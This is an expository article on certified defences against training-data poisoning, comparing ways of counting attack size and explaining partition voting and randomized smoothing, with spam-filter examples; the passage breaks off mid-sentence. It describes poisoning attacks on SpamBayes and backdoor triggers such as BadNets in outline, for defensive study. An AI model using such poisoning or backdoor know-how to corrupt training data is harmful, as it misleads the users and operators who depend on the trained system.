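# Measuring attack size by symmetric difference in certified defences against training-set poisoning

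## What a certificate against training-set poisoning promises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds to the training set or tampers with it so that the trained model makes errors where the attacker wants them, without ever touching the finished model. A certified defence is a training method that comes with a proof that the prediction on a given input stays the same as long as the attacker has changed the training set by no more than a stated amount. This amount, a number $r$, is the attacker's budget. Papers measure it in several ways, and a certificate means little to a reader who does not know which one the paper uses.

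### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Many spam filters, for example, learn from user reports. Suppose a mail provider retrains its filter every week on messages that users have marked as "spam" or "not spam". A spammer who controls a few thousand accounts can mark his own messages as "not spam", and after the next retraining the filter treats their wording as typical of legitimate mail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts of this kind against Gmail between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

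An attacker can also make a filter block legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent the SpamBayes filter spam messages full of ordinary words. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, so training on these messages raised the spam scores of those words, and the filter began to divert legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on. The 1% figure somewhat understates the attack's size, because each message contained a whole dictionary. At 204 messages, the attack contained six to seven times as many words as the original dataset. The number of examples was therefore only one possible measure of the attack's size.

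In both cases the attacker wanted broad damage. Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, on a single legitimate email that the victim was due to receive. By adding 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and guessing 30% of each target's words, the attacker changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

Unlike these attacks, a backdoor attack requires a change to the message that the filter later misjudges. The attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the poisoned examples and later adds it to a test input. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and others added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A spammer could do the same with an odd string of characters.

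An attacker who uses a trigger changes the test input as well as the training set, whereas an attack without a trigger changes only the training set. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, therefore treat the training set and the test input as one joint input and limit the changes to each separately. A certificate that covers only the training set still applies to a message that already contains the trigger. It guarantees that the filter gives that message the label it would have received after clean training, but not that the message would get the same label without the trigger.

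### The form of the guarantee

Call the dataset that the learner would have received had no attacker interfered the clean training set, $D$. The poisoned training set, $D'$, is what remains after the attacker's insertions, removals or modifications. If $f_D(x)$ is the prediction on input $x$ after training on $D$, a certificate with budget $r$ has the form

$$f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } d(D, D') \le r,$$

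where $d$ is some way of counting the changes between two datasets. The largest $r$ for which the defender can prove this is the certified radius of $x$.

A certificate covers every dataset within the budget, including those that nobody has thought of constructing, so it needs no assumption about the attacker's skill. Testing can't give this guarantee, because a defence that withstands all known attacks may still fail against a new one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, grant their attacker the dataset, the model architecture, the training order and the hyperparameters.

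The radius is usually a lower bound. An input with a certified radius of 9 may withstand 200 changes, even though the proof technique can guarantee only 9. *Exact* methods, which find the true threshold, are rarer; *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents one for ordinary training procedures. A radius of 0 is always valid but useless, as *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) points out. Definitions of the radius can also differ by one between papers. Ghitu and Wicker define their "stability radius" as the smallest budget at which some poisoned dataset changes the output, so the largest safe budget is one less.

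A certificate can be centred on either the clean dataset or the received one. A researcher with a benchmark trains on clean data and asks what an attacker could have done to it, while a mail provider has only the reports that arrived, which may be poisoned. The same proof can cover both cases, provided that $d$ gives the same count in either direction. If the received dataset lies within $r$ changes of the clean one, the clean one then lies within $r$ changes of the received one. A certificate for the received data therefore guarantees that training on the clean data would have led to the same prediction, even though the provider never sees the clean data.

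Each test input has its own radius, and researchers need a summary for the whole test set. The usual one is certified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $r$. Take five invented test messages:

| Message | Correct prediction? | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 |
| B | yes | 3 |
| C | yes | 7 |
| D | yes | 12 |
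| E | no | 9 |

Certified accuracy is 80% at $r = 0$, 60% at $r = 3$, 40% at $r = 5$ and 20% at $r = 10$. Message E does not count towards certified accuracy at any $r$, although its prediction is more stable than most.

Median certified robustness summarises this curve as the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. In the table it is 3. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, report a median of 509 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and of 9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 50,000. Both figures count insertions plus removals. One of their CIFAR-10 models has no median because it classifies only 44.52% of the test images correctly before any attack. The median also doesn't show how much clean accuracy was lost to achieve it. The MNIST model with the median of 509 has a clean accuracy of 93.36%,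 while another version has a median of only 448 but a clean accuracy of 95.85%.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

A certificate proves that the prediction would have been the same, but not that it is right. Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways".

A filter that labels every message "spam", whatever its training data, has an unlimited certified radius on every input but is useless. On a test set that is half spam, it reaches a certified accuracy of 50% at any budget, so a figure near 50% on a two-class task is unimpressive.

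Rosenfeld justifies this kind of guarantee by arguing that some decisions, such as those about loans or parole, call for assurance that nobody forced the outcome by tampering with the data. The guarantee is also practical, because a learner can seldom determine whether its prediction is correct but can determine how far the prediction depends on a few examples. The formal definition in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) therefore requires the robustness claim to hold whether or not the prediction is correct.

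Balcan, Blum and Hanneke (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give a stronger guarantee that the predicted label is correct as long as the attacker stays within the budget. This requires an assumption about how true labels relate to inputs, because a stable prediction can still be wrong. Their efficient algorithms cover linear separators over log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

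For generated text, stability can be more than the user needs. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of cleaning advice. Poisoning that changes the first word of an answer from "You" to "To" breaks stability but does no harm, whereas changing "bleach and water" to "bleach with ammonia" could hurt someone. They therefore define a second, weaker property called validity, which holds when no poisoned dataset within the same budget $r$ can make the model produce an output from a specified harmful set.

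### One input or the average

All of the guarantees so far are pointwise, meaning that each concerns one test input. An older kind concerns average performance. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) start with $n$ clean examples from a fixed distribution and let the attacker add $\epsilon n$ examples of any sort, but not remove or modify any. They allow only additions because deployed systems constantly collect new data, whereas changing stored data would require a break-in. The defender discards outliers, such as examples too far from the centre of their class, and then fits a classifier to the rest by minimising a convex loss.

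The bound rests on a simple observation. An added example has an effect only if it passes the outlier filter. For a given model $\theta$, the worst that the attacker can do is to repeat the single most damaging example that passes. This gives the quantity

$$U(\theta) = \text{average loss on the clean data} + \epsilon \times \text{largest loss on any example that passes}.$$

The smallest value of $U$ over all models is an approximate ceiling on the test loss. To compute it, the algorithm finds the worst permitted example for the current model, adjusts the model and repeats. The examples it collects form an actual attack, which shows how close to the ceiling an attacker can come.

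The ceiling is only approximate because it depends on two assumptions: that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data from the same distribution, and that the outlier filter does not remove clean examples that matter.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that knows the true class centres. For telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, they certified an error of at most 7% after an attacker added 30% poison, and none of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. Results were much worse on IMDB film reviews, where 3% poison, or 750 reviews added to 25,000, raised the error from 12% to 23%. No real defender knows the true centres, and when the filter had to estimate them from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift the estimates. With 30% poison, the error on the digits then rose to 40%. Computing the certificate also requires the clean dataset, so Steinhardt and colleagues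 offer it as a tool for assessing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

Learning theory had earlier produced average guarantees of this sort for replaced examples. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced a model that *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes as letting the adversary choose which examples to corrupt. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) puts the achievable error at about 1.5 times the corruption rate.

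A guarantee about the average error rate doesn't limit which inputs are misclassified. If at most 7% of messages are misclassified, an attacker who cares about one competitor's bid may still be able to place that bid among the 7%. A pointwise certificate rules out such targeting for the inputs it covers, without any assumption about the distribution of the data. Levine and Feizi let the attacker poison the dataset differently for each test input, using the full budget each time.

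A pointwise certificate also bounds average accuracy from below, at least on a fixed test set. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy at $r$ stays correct under any attack of size $r$, so accuracy on that test set cannot fall below the certified figure. The true worst case may be much milder, because an attacker has to fool all the inputs with one poisoned dataset. Collective certificates exploit this constraint. A bound on average error, however, gives no radius for any particular input.

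### Why a majority vote limits the influence of one example

It is hard to analyse how a neural network responds to changes in its training data, and most pointwise certificates avoid doing so by using a majority vote. Suppose the mail provider sorts its user reports into 100 groups and trains a separate filter on each. To classify a new message, it runs all 100 filters and uses the most common label. Say 70 filters label the message "spam" and 30 label it "not spam".

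Suppose a spammer inserts one forged report. It lands in one group, so the other 99 groups are unchanged and their filters give the same answers as before. In the worst case, the remaining filter switches its vote and the count becomes 69 to 31. Nineteen forged reports can affect at most 19 filters, which leaves a count of 51 to 49 in the worst case. A twentieth could produce a tie. The message therefore has a certified radius of 19 insertions, which the provider can establish by counting votes, without knowing what happens inside the filters.

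The argument depends on how the provider forms the groups. If it dealt the reports out in order of arrival, one early insertion could push every later report into the next group and disturb all 100 filters. Levine and Feizi assign each example by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself, so changes elsewhere in the dataset cannot move it. Ordinary bagging, in which each model trains on its own random sample of the data, also takes a vote, but one poisoned example can enter many samples and influence many votes. Rosenfeld's defence averages over models trained with some labels flipped at random. Its proof is different, but a wider margin still gives a larger radius.

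Separate groups have a drawback, since each filter learns from only a hundredth of the reports. The figure of 19 applies when the spammer forges new reports. If the spammer alters an existing report instead, it may move to another group, and then two filters change. The same vote of 70 to 30 therefore guarantees safety against only nine alterations. For this reason, Levine and Feizi count an altered example as two changes. The certificates in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* count a replaced example as one, and the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues don't cover replacement because their attacker can only add examples. A reader therefore has to check what $r$ counts in each certificate before comparing their radii.

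## Counting insertions, removals and modifications against a clean dataset

Two numbers are enough to compare a clean training set $D$ with a poisoned training set $D'$. Let $a$ be the number of clean examples removed and $b$ the number of examples inserted. The two datasets have $|D \cap D'|$ examples in common, so

$$a = |D| - |D \cap D'|, \qquad b = |D'| - |D \cap D'|.$$

An example here is a pair of features and a label, so a message labelled "spam" and the same message labelled "not spam" are different examples. Relabelling the message removes one example from the dataset and inserts another, which adds one to both $a$ and $b$. Any other modification does the same. Published certificates differ in how they calculate a budget from $a$ and $b$.

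### Four budgets

The symmetric difference is the sum of the two numbers:

$$d_{\text{sym}}(D, D') = |D \setminus D'| + |D' \setminus D| = a + b.$$

Levine and Feizi define the size of an attack this way, and *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* credits them with extending earlier certificates to attacks that add or remove examples. The sum suits their vote over separate groups, because an insertion or a removal can change one vote, while a modification can change two and so must count as two. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) keeps the measure and describes it as the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns one dataset into the other.

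The edit distance also allows modifications and counts each of them once. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write it as

$$d_{\text{edit}}(D, D') = \max\{|D|, |D'|\} - |D \cap D'| = \max(a, b).$$

The second equality follows from the formulas for $a$ and $b$. The larger number is the right count because a removed example and an inserted one can be paired as a single modification. Pairing as many as possible gives $\min(a,b)$ modifications and leaves $|a-b|$ pure insertions or pure removals, for a total of $\max(a,b)$. Fewer steps are not enough, because each step reduces $a$ by at most one and $b$ by at most one.

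Jia and colleagues wanted a single guarantee against modified, deleted and inserted examples, because earlier certificates based on random noise covered only changes to existing ones. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) uses the same formula, under the name "poisoning size", for classifiers that take a vote among the training examples closest to the input. One of the attackers in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* is also bounded by edit distance, though it is described as removing up to $r$ examples and then adding up to $r$. The conditions $a \le r$ and $b \le r$ are together equivalent to $\max(a,b) \le r$, so the edit-distance budget is $r$ rather than $2r$.

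A replacement-only budget fixes the size of the dataset, so that $a = b$, and limits the number of modified examples. Statisticians use it in the strong contamination model. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) defines this model as one in which the algorithm specifies a sample size $n$, $n$ clean samples are drawn, and an adversary who has seen them all replaces any $\lceil \epsilon n \rceil$ of them. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) calls it the counterpart of Bshouty and colleagues' nasty noise model for data without labels. Among current certified defences, Rose and Oprea's allows replacements but no insertions or deletions. Each poisoned example therefore has a clean original at the same position, which an inserted example would lack, so the defence can also limit how far the example's features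 or label may move from that original.

Other papers set separate limits for each kind of change. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker insert $r_{\text{ins}}$ examples, delete $r_{\text{del}}$ and modify $r_{\text{mod}}$. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows the advantage of separating them. It distinguishes six attackers by which changes they can make. An attacker who can make all three kinds of change, up to a budget of $\rho$, can leave the dataset with any size from $n - \rho$ to $n + \rho$. If the attacker can only insert and modify, the size lies between $n$ and $n + \rho$, and if the attacker can only modify, it stays at $n$. The proof has to hold for the worst size in the range, so a narrower range can increase the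 certified radius but never reduce it. The six cases don't include an attacker who can insert and delete but not modify, because deleting $k$ examples and inserting $k$ new ones has the same effect as modifying $k$.

### One small dataset under all four budgets

Take an invented training set of six messages. A spammer inserts two messages, removes one and relabels one.

| Message | Label in $D$ | Label in $D'$ |
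|---|---|---|
| Lunch at noon? | not spam | not spam |
| Minutes of the meeting | not spam | not spam |
| Your train ticket | not spam | not spam |
| You have won a prize | spam | spam |
| Cheap pills | spam | (removed) |
| Instant loan | spam | not spam |
| Cheap watches | (absent) | not spam |
| Loan without checks | (absent) | not spam |

The two datasets share four examples. Two clean examples are gone, "Cheap pills" and the original version of "Instant loan", so $a = 2$. Three examples are new, the two inserted messages and the relabelled version of "Instant loan", so $b = 3$. The dataset has grown from six to seven examples.

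| Budget | Size of this attack |
|---|---|
| Symmetric difference | $2 + 3 = 5$ |
| Edit distance | $\max(6, 7) - 4 = 3$ |
| Replacement-only | not covered at any budget |
| Separate limits (insertions, removals, modifications) | (2, 1, 1), (1, 0, 2) or (3, 2, 0) |

The spammer took four actions, but the edit distance is three, because turning "Cheap pills" into "Cheap watches", relabelling "Instant loan" and inserting "Loan without checks" would produce the same poisoned dataset. The number of actions an attacker takes can therefore exceed the edit distance, which depends only on the two datasets.

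For the same reason, three different triples describe the attack when insertions, deletions and modifications have separate limits, and a certificate covers the attack if any one of the triples falls within its limits. Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that, when a hash function divides the data into separate groups, an attacker can affect at most $r_{\text{ins}} + r_{\text{del}} + 2r_{\text{mod}}$ of them. This bound is five for all three triples, which equals the symmetric difference.

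The replacement-only budget cannot measure this attack because the dataset changed size. Without "Loan without checks", $D'$ would have six messages, and $a$ and $b$ would both be 2. The symmetric difference would be 4, and both the edit distance and the number of replacements would be 2.

### Converting one radius into another

The sum of two numbers is the larger plus the smaller, and the smaller lies between zero and the larger. Hence

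$$\max(a,b) \;\le\; a + b \;\le\; 2\max(a,b).$$

The left-hand inequality is an equality when $a$ or $b$ is zero (pure insertion or pure removal), and the right-hand one is an equality when $a = b$ (pure replacement). On a graph of $b$ against $a$, the datasets within a symmetric difference of $r$ fill a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$. The datasets within an edit distance of $r$ fill the square of side $r$, and replacements lie on its diagonal $a = b$.

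Suppose a defender has proved a symmetric-difference radius of $\rho$. If the edit distance is at most $\lfloor \rho/2 \rfloor$, then the symmetric difference $a + b$ is at most $2\lfloor \rho/2 \rfloor \le \rho$, so the certificate guarantees an edit radius of $\lfloor \rho/2 \rfloor$. It can't guarantee a larger one without further information, because $\lfloor \rho/2 \rfloor + 1$ modifications would bring the symmetric difference above $\rho$.

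In the other direction, an edit radius of $r$ guarantees a symmetric-difference radius of $r$, because $a + b \le r$ implies $\max(a,b) \le r$. Again, no larger radius follows, since $r + 1$ insertions lie outside both budgets. Converting back and forth loses information, so it is best to keep the radius in the form the defender proved. For example, an edit radius of 10 becomes a symmetric-difference radius of 10, which converts back to an edit radius of only 5.

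The same reasoning extends to the other two budgets:

| Proved radius | Symmetric difference | Edit distance | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric difference $\rho$ | $\rho$ | $\lfloor \rho/2 \rfloor$ | $\lfloor \rho/2 \rfloor$ |
| Edit distance $r$ | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ |
| Replacements $m$ | 0 | 0 | $m$ |
| Separate limits $(i, d, m)$ | $\min(i, d)$ | $\min(i, d)$ | $m + \min(i, d)$ |

The zeros mean that a replacement-only certificate does not cover even a single inserted example. Separate limits on insertions, removals and modifications convert poorly for a similar reason. With limits of 200 insertions, no removals and 50 modifications, the guarantee does not cover even one removal, so the radius is zero in both general measures.

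An attacker limited to $i$ insertions, $d$ removals and $m$ modifications can, in the worst case, reach $a = d + m$ and $b = i + m$. A symmetric-difference certificate therefore covers this attacker if $i + d + 2m \le \rho$, and an edit-distance certificate does if $\max(i, d) + m \le r$. The limits $(i, d, m) = (2, 1, 1)$ from the small dataset require $\rho \ge 5$ or $r \ge 3$.

The conversion can change which of two defences looks stronger. Wang and colleagues compare Levine and Feizi's partition method with bagging defences on CIFAR-10. With 10 poisoned examples, the partition method certifies more than 46% of test images and bagging less than 40%. With 20, the figures are about 34% and less than 25%. The comparison is fair for insertions because both methods count them the same way. But certifying against 10 modified examples requires a symmetric-difference radius of 20 for the partition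 method, which lowers its figure to about 34%, while bagging keeps its figure for 10 and may be ahead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bagging papers use a "somewhat more general threat model", but that model is more general only when both budgets are the same number.

The factor of two can also be too cautious for a particular method. Levine and Feizi's median radius of 509 on MNIST converts to 254 modifications of any kind. But their experiments assign each image to a group using only the sum of its pixel values. A relabelled image therefore stays in its group and can change only one vote instead of two, so the same vote gap is enough to withstand 509 label changes. Readers must halve the stated radius unless they know that the method's grouping rule makes this unnecessary.

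### Duplicates

Suppose a spammer reports the same message as "not spam" 50 times. In a set, an element is either present or absent, so the 50 reports count as one insertion, or as none if the dataset already contained that report. A multiset records how often each element occurs. If $m_D(z)$ is the number of copies of example $z$ in $D$, then

$$a = \sum_z \max\{m_D(z) - m_{D'}(z),\, 0\}, \qquad b = \sum_z \max\{m_{D'}(z) - m_D(z),\, 0\},$$

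and the 50 reports count as 50 insertions. Levine and Feizi define a training set as a set, whereas Wang and colleagues use a multiset.

Whether copies of an example are counted separately matters because repetition is a natural form of attack. The worst-case attack in the analysis by Steinhardt and colleagues consists of copies of a single example, so its size would be one if only distinct examples were counted. A certificate that counts this way is therefore sound only if repetition gives the attacker no extra influence. Removing duplicates before training would ensure this. Voting over separate groups also ensures it, even with duplicates left in, if an example's group depends only on its content. All copies then go to the same group, where together they can change only one vote. In bagging, copies have more influence because each one gives the example another chance to enter a random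 sample.

Contradictory labels can reduce the symmetric difference for a relabelling from the usual 2 to 1. Suppose two users report the same message, one as "spam" and the other as "not spam". If an attacker changes the first label to "not spam", the two examples become identical and a set keeps only one of them. Levine and Feizi discuss this case for their separate defence against label changes, which counts each change once. They store each message once with the set of labels it has received, and count any change to that set as one label flip. None of their image datasets contained such repeats, but a mail provider's user reports would contain many.

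### The order of the data

Shuffling the data changes neither $a$ nor $b$, but it can change the trained model and its predictions, because neural networks usually learn from examples in sequence. A certificate in terms of symmetric difference covers every dataset at distance zero, including every reordering of the clean one, so the training method must ensure that the certified prediction holds for all of them. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each group by pixel values and label before training, and fix the random seed. In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, every attacker may reorder the data, and the reordering does not count towards the size of the attack.

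Other distances do depend on order. OpenDP, a software library for differential privacy (the release of statistics that reveal little about any one record), defines four of the distances in use and shows how much they can differ. Take the six clean messages and move the first one to the end:

| Distance in OpenDP | What it counts | Moving one message |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric distance | additions and removals, ignoring order | 0 |
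| Change-one distance | replaced examples, ignoring order | 0 |
| Insert-delete distance | insertions and deletions at specific positions | 2 |
| Hamming distance | positions at which two datasets of equal length differ | 6 |

The change-one distance is half the symmetric distance and requires a known, fixed dataset size. It equals the Hamming distance only if the unchanged examples keep their positions. Rose and Oprea count positions, so moving one message would use up a budget of six. This difference doesn't matter for a learner that ignores order, because one can line up the unchanged examples before counting.

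### Counts and fractions

Many papers state the budget as a percentage, which has a clear meaning when the dataset size is fixed. Rose and Oprea report results by the fraction of the training set that the attacker replaces. In their dataset of 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, 2% is about 260 images. Even with a fixed size, rounding can matter when the dataset is small. The strong contamination model rounds up, so at 20% an adversary may replace two of six examples. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) rounds down for an adversary who removes examples, so at 20% the adversary may remove only one of six.

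When the attacker inserts examples, the percentage also depends on the denominator. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add $\epsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones, a fraction of the clean total. In the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes it, $(1-\eta)n$ of the $n$ samples that the learner receives are clean. The fraction $\eta$ therefore refers to the poisoned total. The two are related by

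$$\eta = \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With 1,000 clean messages, a 30% attack as Steinhardt and colleagues define it inserts 300 messages, which make up 23% of the 1,300 in the poisoned training set. The attacker would need to insert about 429 messages for the poison to make up 30% of that set. The difference is slight for small attacks; at $\epsilon = 1\%$, $\eta$ is 0.99%.

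Removals reverse the relation because they make the poisoned dataset smaller than the clean one. If an attacker removes 200 of 1,000 messages, the loss is 20% of the clean dataset but 25% of what is left. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* uses the clean total. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) instead defines removal at level $\varepsilon$ as keeping at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the original distribution. At $\varepsilon = 25\%$ that share is 80%, so $\varepsilon$ is a percentage of what remains. If it were a percentage of the clean total, the share would be 75%.

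A percentage can also leave it unclear which distance a paper uses. In the six-message example, the symmetric difference of 5 is 83% of the clean total and 71% of the poisoned total, while the edit distance of 3 is 50% and 43%. Replacing every example gives an edit distance of 100% of the clean total but a symmetric difference of 200%.

For some comparisons, it is more informative to divide the radius by the size of one class than by the size of the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi's median radius is 9 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on a set of German traffic signs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while the traffic-sign set has 39,209 images in 43 classes, an average of about 900 per class. The radius is therefore about 0.2% of a class on CIFAR-10 and about 2% on the traffic signs, a much larger relative difference than between the radii themselves.

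### Matching the budget to the attacker

The symmetric difference fits data that arrive or go missing independently. For example, a spammer can forge some of the reports a mail provider receives each week and perhaps stop others from arriving. If the spammer forges 100 reports and suppresses 100 genuine ones, the symmetric difference is 200, because it counts every forgery and every suppression. The edit distance is 100, because it pairs each forgery with a suppressed report as though the spammer had altered a single record. The symmetric difference is easier to use if the provider estimates forgeries and suppressions separately and wants to limit their total.

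A replacement budget suits a fixed set of records that the attacker partly controls. Suppose a hospital trains a model on one record for each of 10,000 patients, and an attacker gains access to 100 of those records. The attacker can write anything into them but can't enrol or delete patients. The natural size of this attack is 100, however much of each record changes. Its symmetric difference is 200, which is correct but makes a certificate with a radius of 150 appear to fail against an attack on 100 records. The weakness of a replacement budget is that it assumes no records can be added or removed, so a certificate based on it no longer applies if the attacker can register even one fictitious patient.

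Edit distance gives the hospital's attacker the natural count of 100 and still allows the list to grow or shrink. It is the safer choice when the defender can bound the number of compromised records but doesn't know whether the attacker will alter, delete or add to them. The drawback is that the certificate must withstand $r$ removals together with $r$ insertions, which is more than many attackers could manage. Edit distance and symmetric difference give the same count for insertions alone, which Wang and colleagues regard as probably the most practical threat.

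Separate limits let a defender make full use of what it knows. If stored reports are well protected but anyone can submit new ones, the provider can allow for 500 insertions, no removals and five modifications, without also having to protect against 500 removals. Unlike the two general distances, however, these limits depend on which dataset is the starting point. The attacker's insertions count as removals when measured from the received dataset back to the clean one, so a provider who certifies around the received dataset has to swap the insertion and removal limits.

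## Why perturbation budgets for test inputs do not carry over

Much of the research on certified defences concerns evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input that a trained model has to classify. The usual budgets for these attacks limit how far the attacker may change one input, and are poorly suited to training sets.

An image with $d$ pixel values is a list of $d$ numbers. If the attacker adds $\delta_j$ to the $j$-th number, the usual measure of the attack is an $\ell_p$ norm,

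$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} |\delta_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is ordinary Euclidean length, and for $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any one value. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the values that changed, regardless of how much. A budget of $\varepsilon$ allows every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, a region known as an $\ell_p$ ball. These budgets are small. According to *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), the state-of-the-art defence correctly classifies 71% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under any $\ell_2$ change of up to half the range of a single pixel.

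That defence uses randomized smoothing, which treats the model as a black box. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. A small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class receives a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$. The prediction then stays the same for every $\ell_2$ change smaller than

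$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.64. The defender has to estimate the shares from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

### A dataset is not a long image

Rosenfeld points out that randomized smoothing applies to any function, including one that takes in a training set, trains a model and classifies a test input. One could therefore join all the training examples into a single list of numbers and smooth over that list. But a norm compares two lists position by position, so they must have the same length and order. If a spammer inserts one report into a set of 10,000, the clean set has no 10,001st report to subtract from the new one. If the new report goes at the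 front of the list, the norm compares every other report with its neighbour, and the attack looks very large.

Distance is also a poor guide to what a poisoner can do. An evasion attacker often needs the altered image to look unchanged to a person, which justifies a small budget. A spammer can write anything in a forged spam report, because it has no original to resemble. Noise can hide only limited changes, as Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *RAB*, a defence against backdoor attacks. If the noise is uniform on an interval of width 1, no certificate can cover a change larger than 1, because the noisy versions of the original and altered values never coincide.

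An evasion attacker can also prepare a separate change for each input, whereas one poisoned training set acts on all of them.

Smoothing over training sets also takes much more computation than smoothing over test inputs, because each noisy training set requires training a new model, while each noisy image requires only one run of a trained model. A meaningful bound takes thousands of samples, which Rosenfeld calls "wildly intractable" for models trained from scratch. Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To make this feasible, they fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training data, or 1% for ImageNette.

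The number of models also limits the radius. At the error rate of 0.1% that Weber and colleagues allow, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models shows only that the true share is at least 99.3%. In a two-class task this caps $R$ at about $2.5\sigma$. The cap is about $1.8\sigma$ with 200 models and only about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000.

### From changed pixels to changed examples

The $\ell_0$ budget is the test-time measure closest to a count of examples. It limits how many pixels the attacker changes but not how much each one changes, just as the symmetric difference counts an inserted example the same however unusual it is.

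Levine and Feizi built a defence for this budget, randomized ablation, before they turned to poisoning. It makes many copies of an image, keeps a few randomly chosen pixels in each and replaces the rest with a null value that marks them as missing. A base classifier labels each copy, and the majority label becomes the prediction. An altered pixel can affect only the copies that keep it. On ImageNet, this certified the median image against 16 changed pixels. An earlier method by Lee and others, which gave the classifier no way to distinguish original pixels from replaced ones, certified it against only one.

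For poisoning, training examples take the place of pixels. Each copy becomes a random subset of the training set, and each vote comes from a model trained on that subset. Statisticians had long used such subsampling to improve accuracy, but with large subsets. One recommendation was to train each model on half the data. A useful certificate needs much smaller subsets, because at that size a single poisoned example could affect half of the models.

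Levine and Feizi replaced the random subsets with disjoint groups, and they calculated what this costs in the case of flipped labels. In that case the size of the training set stays fixed, like the number of pixels in an image. Suppose an attacker flips $r$ of $m$ labels and each model sees $s$ labels. If the defender chooses these labels at random, the probability that a model sees at least one flipped label is

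$$1 - \binom{m-r}{s}\Big/\binom{m}{s}.$$

With disjoint groups there are $m/s$ models, and $r$ flips can affect at most $r$ of them, or a share of $rs/m$. For 60,000 examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flips, the share of models affected is 15.4% with random subsets and at most 16.7% with disjoint groups. Each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two votes, so the required lead is about 30.8 percentage points for random subsets and 33.3 for disjoint groups.

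The two figures are close because the bound for disjoint groups assumes that every flip lands in a different group. A random subset sometimes contains two or more flips, which wastes part of the attacker's budget, but here that happens in only about 1% of subsets. The difference grows with the number of flips. If all models agree, the 1,200 disjoint groups can withstand at most 600 flips, while random subsets could in principle withstand about 825. But to approach that figure, the defender would have to train a very large number of models and estimate their vote shares precisely, whereas disjoint groups give an exact certificate with 1,200 models.

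Inserting an example also enlarges the training set, whereas perturbing an image leaves its number of pixels unchanged. The insertion therefore changes the chance that a random subset includes any other example. Grouping examples by their content avoids this problem.

Levine and Feizi had also studied adversarial patches, which cover one contiguous area of an image and so overlap only a limited number of its regions. A dataset has no such geometry, so a poisoner may be able to direct each change at a different group of training examples.

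### One norm over the whole training set

*RAB* keeps the $\ell_2$ norm and applies it to the whole training set at once. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise to the features of every training example, trains a model on the result and repeats this with fresh noise. The models then vote. If the attacker changes the features of example $i$ by $\delta_i$, the prediction is safe as long as

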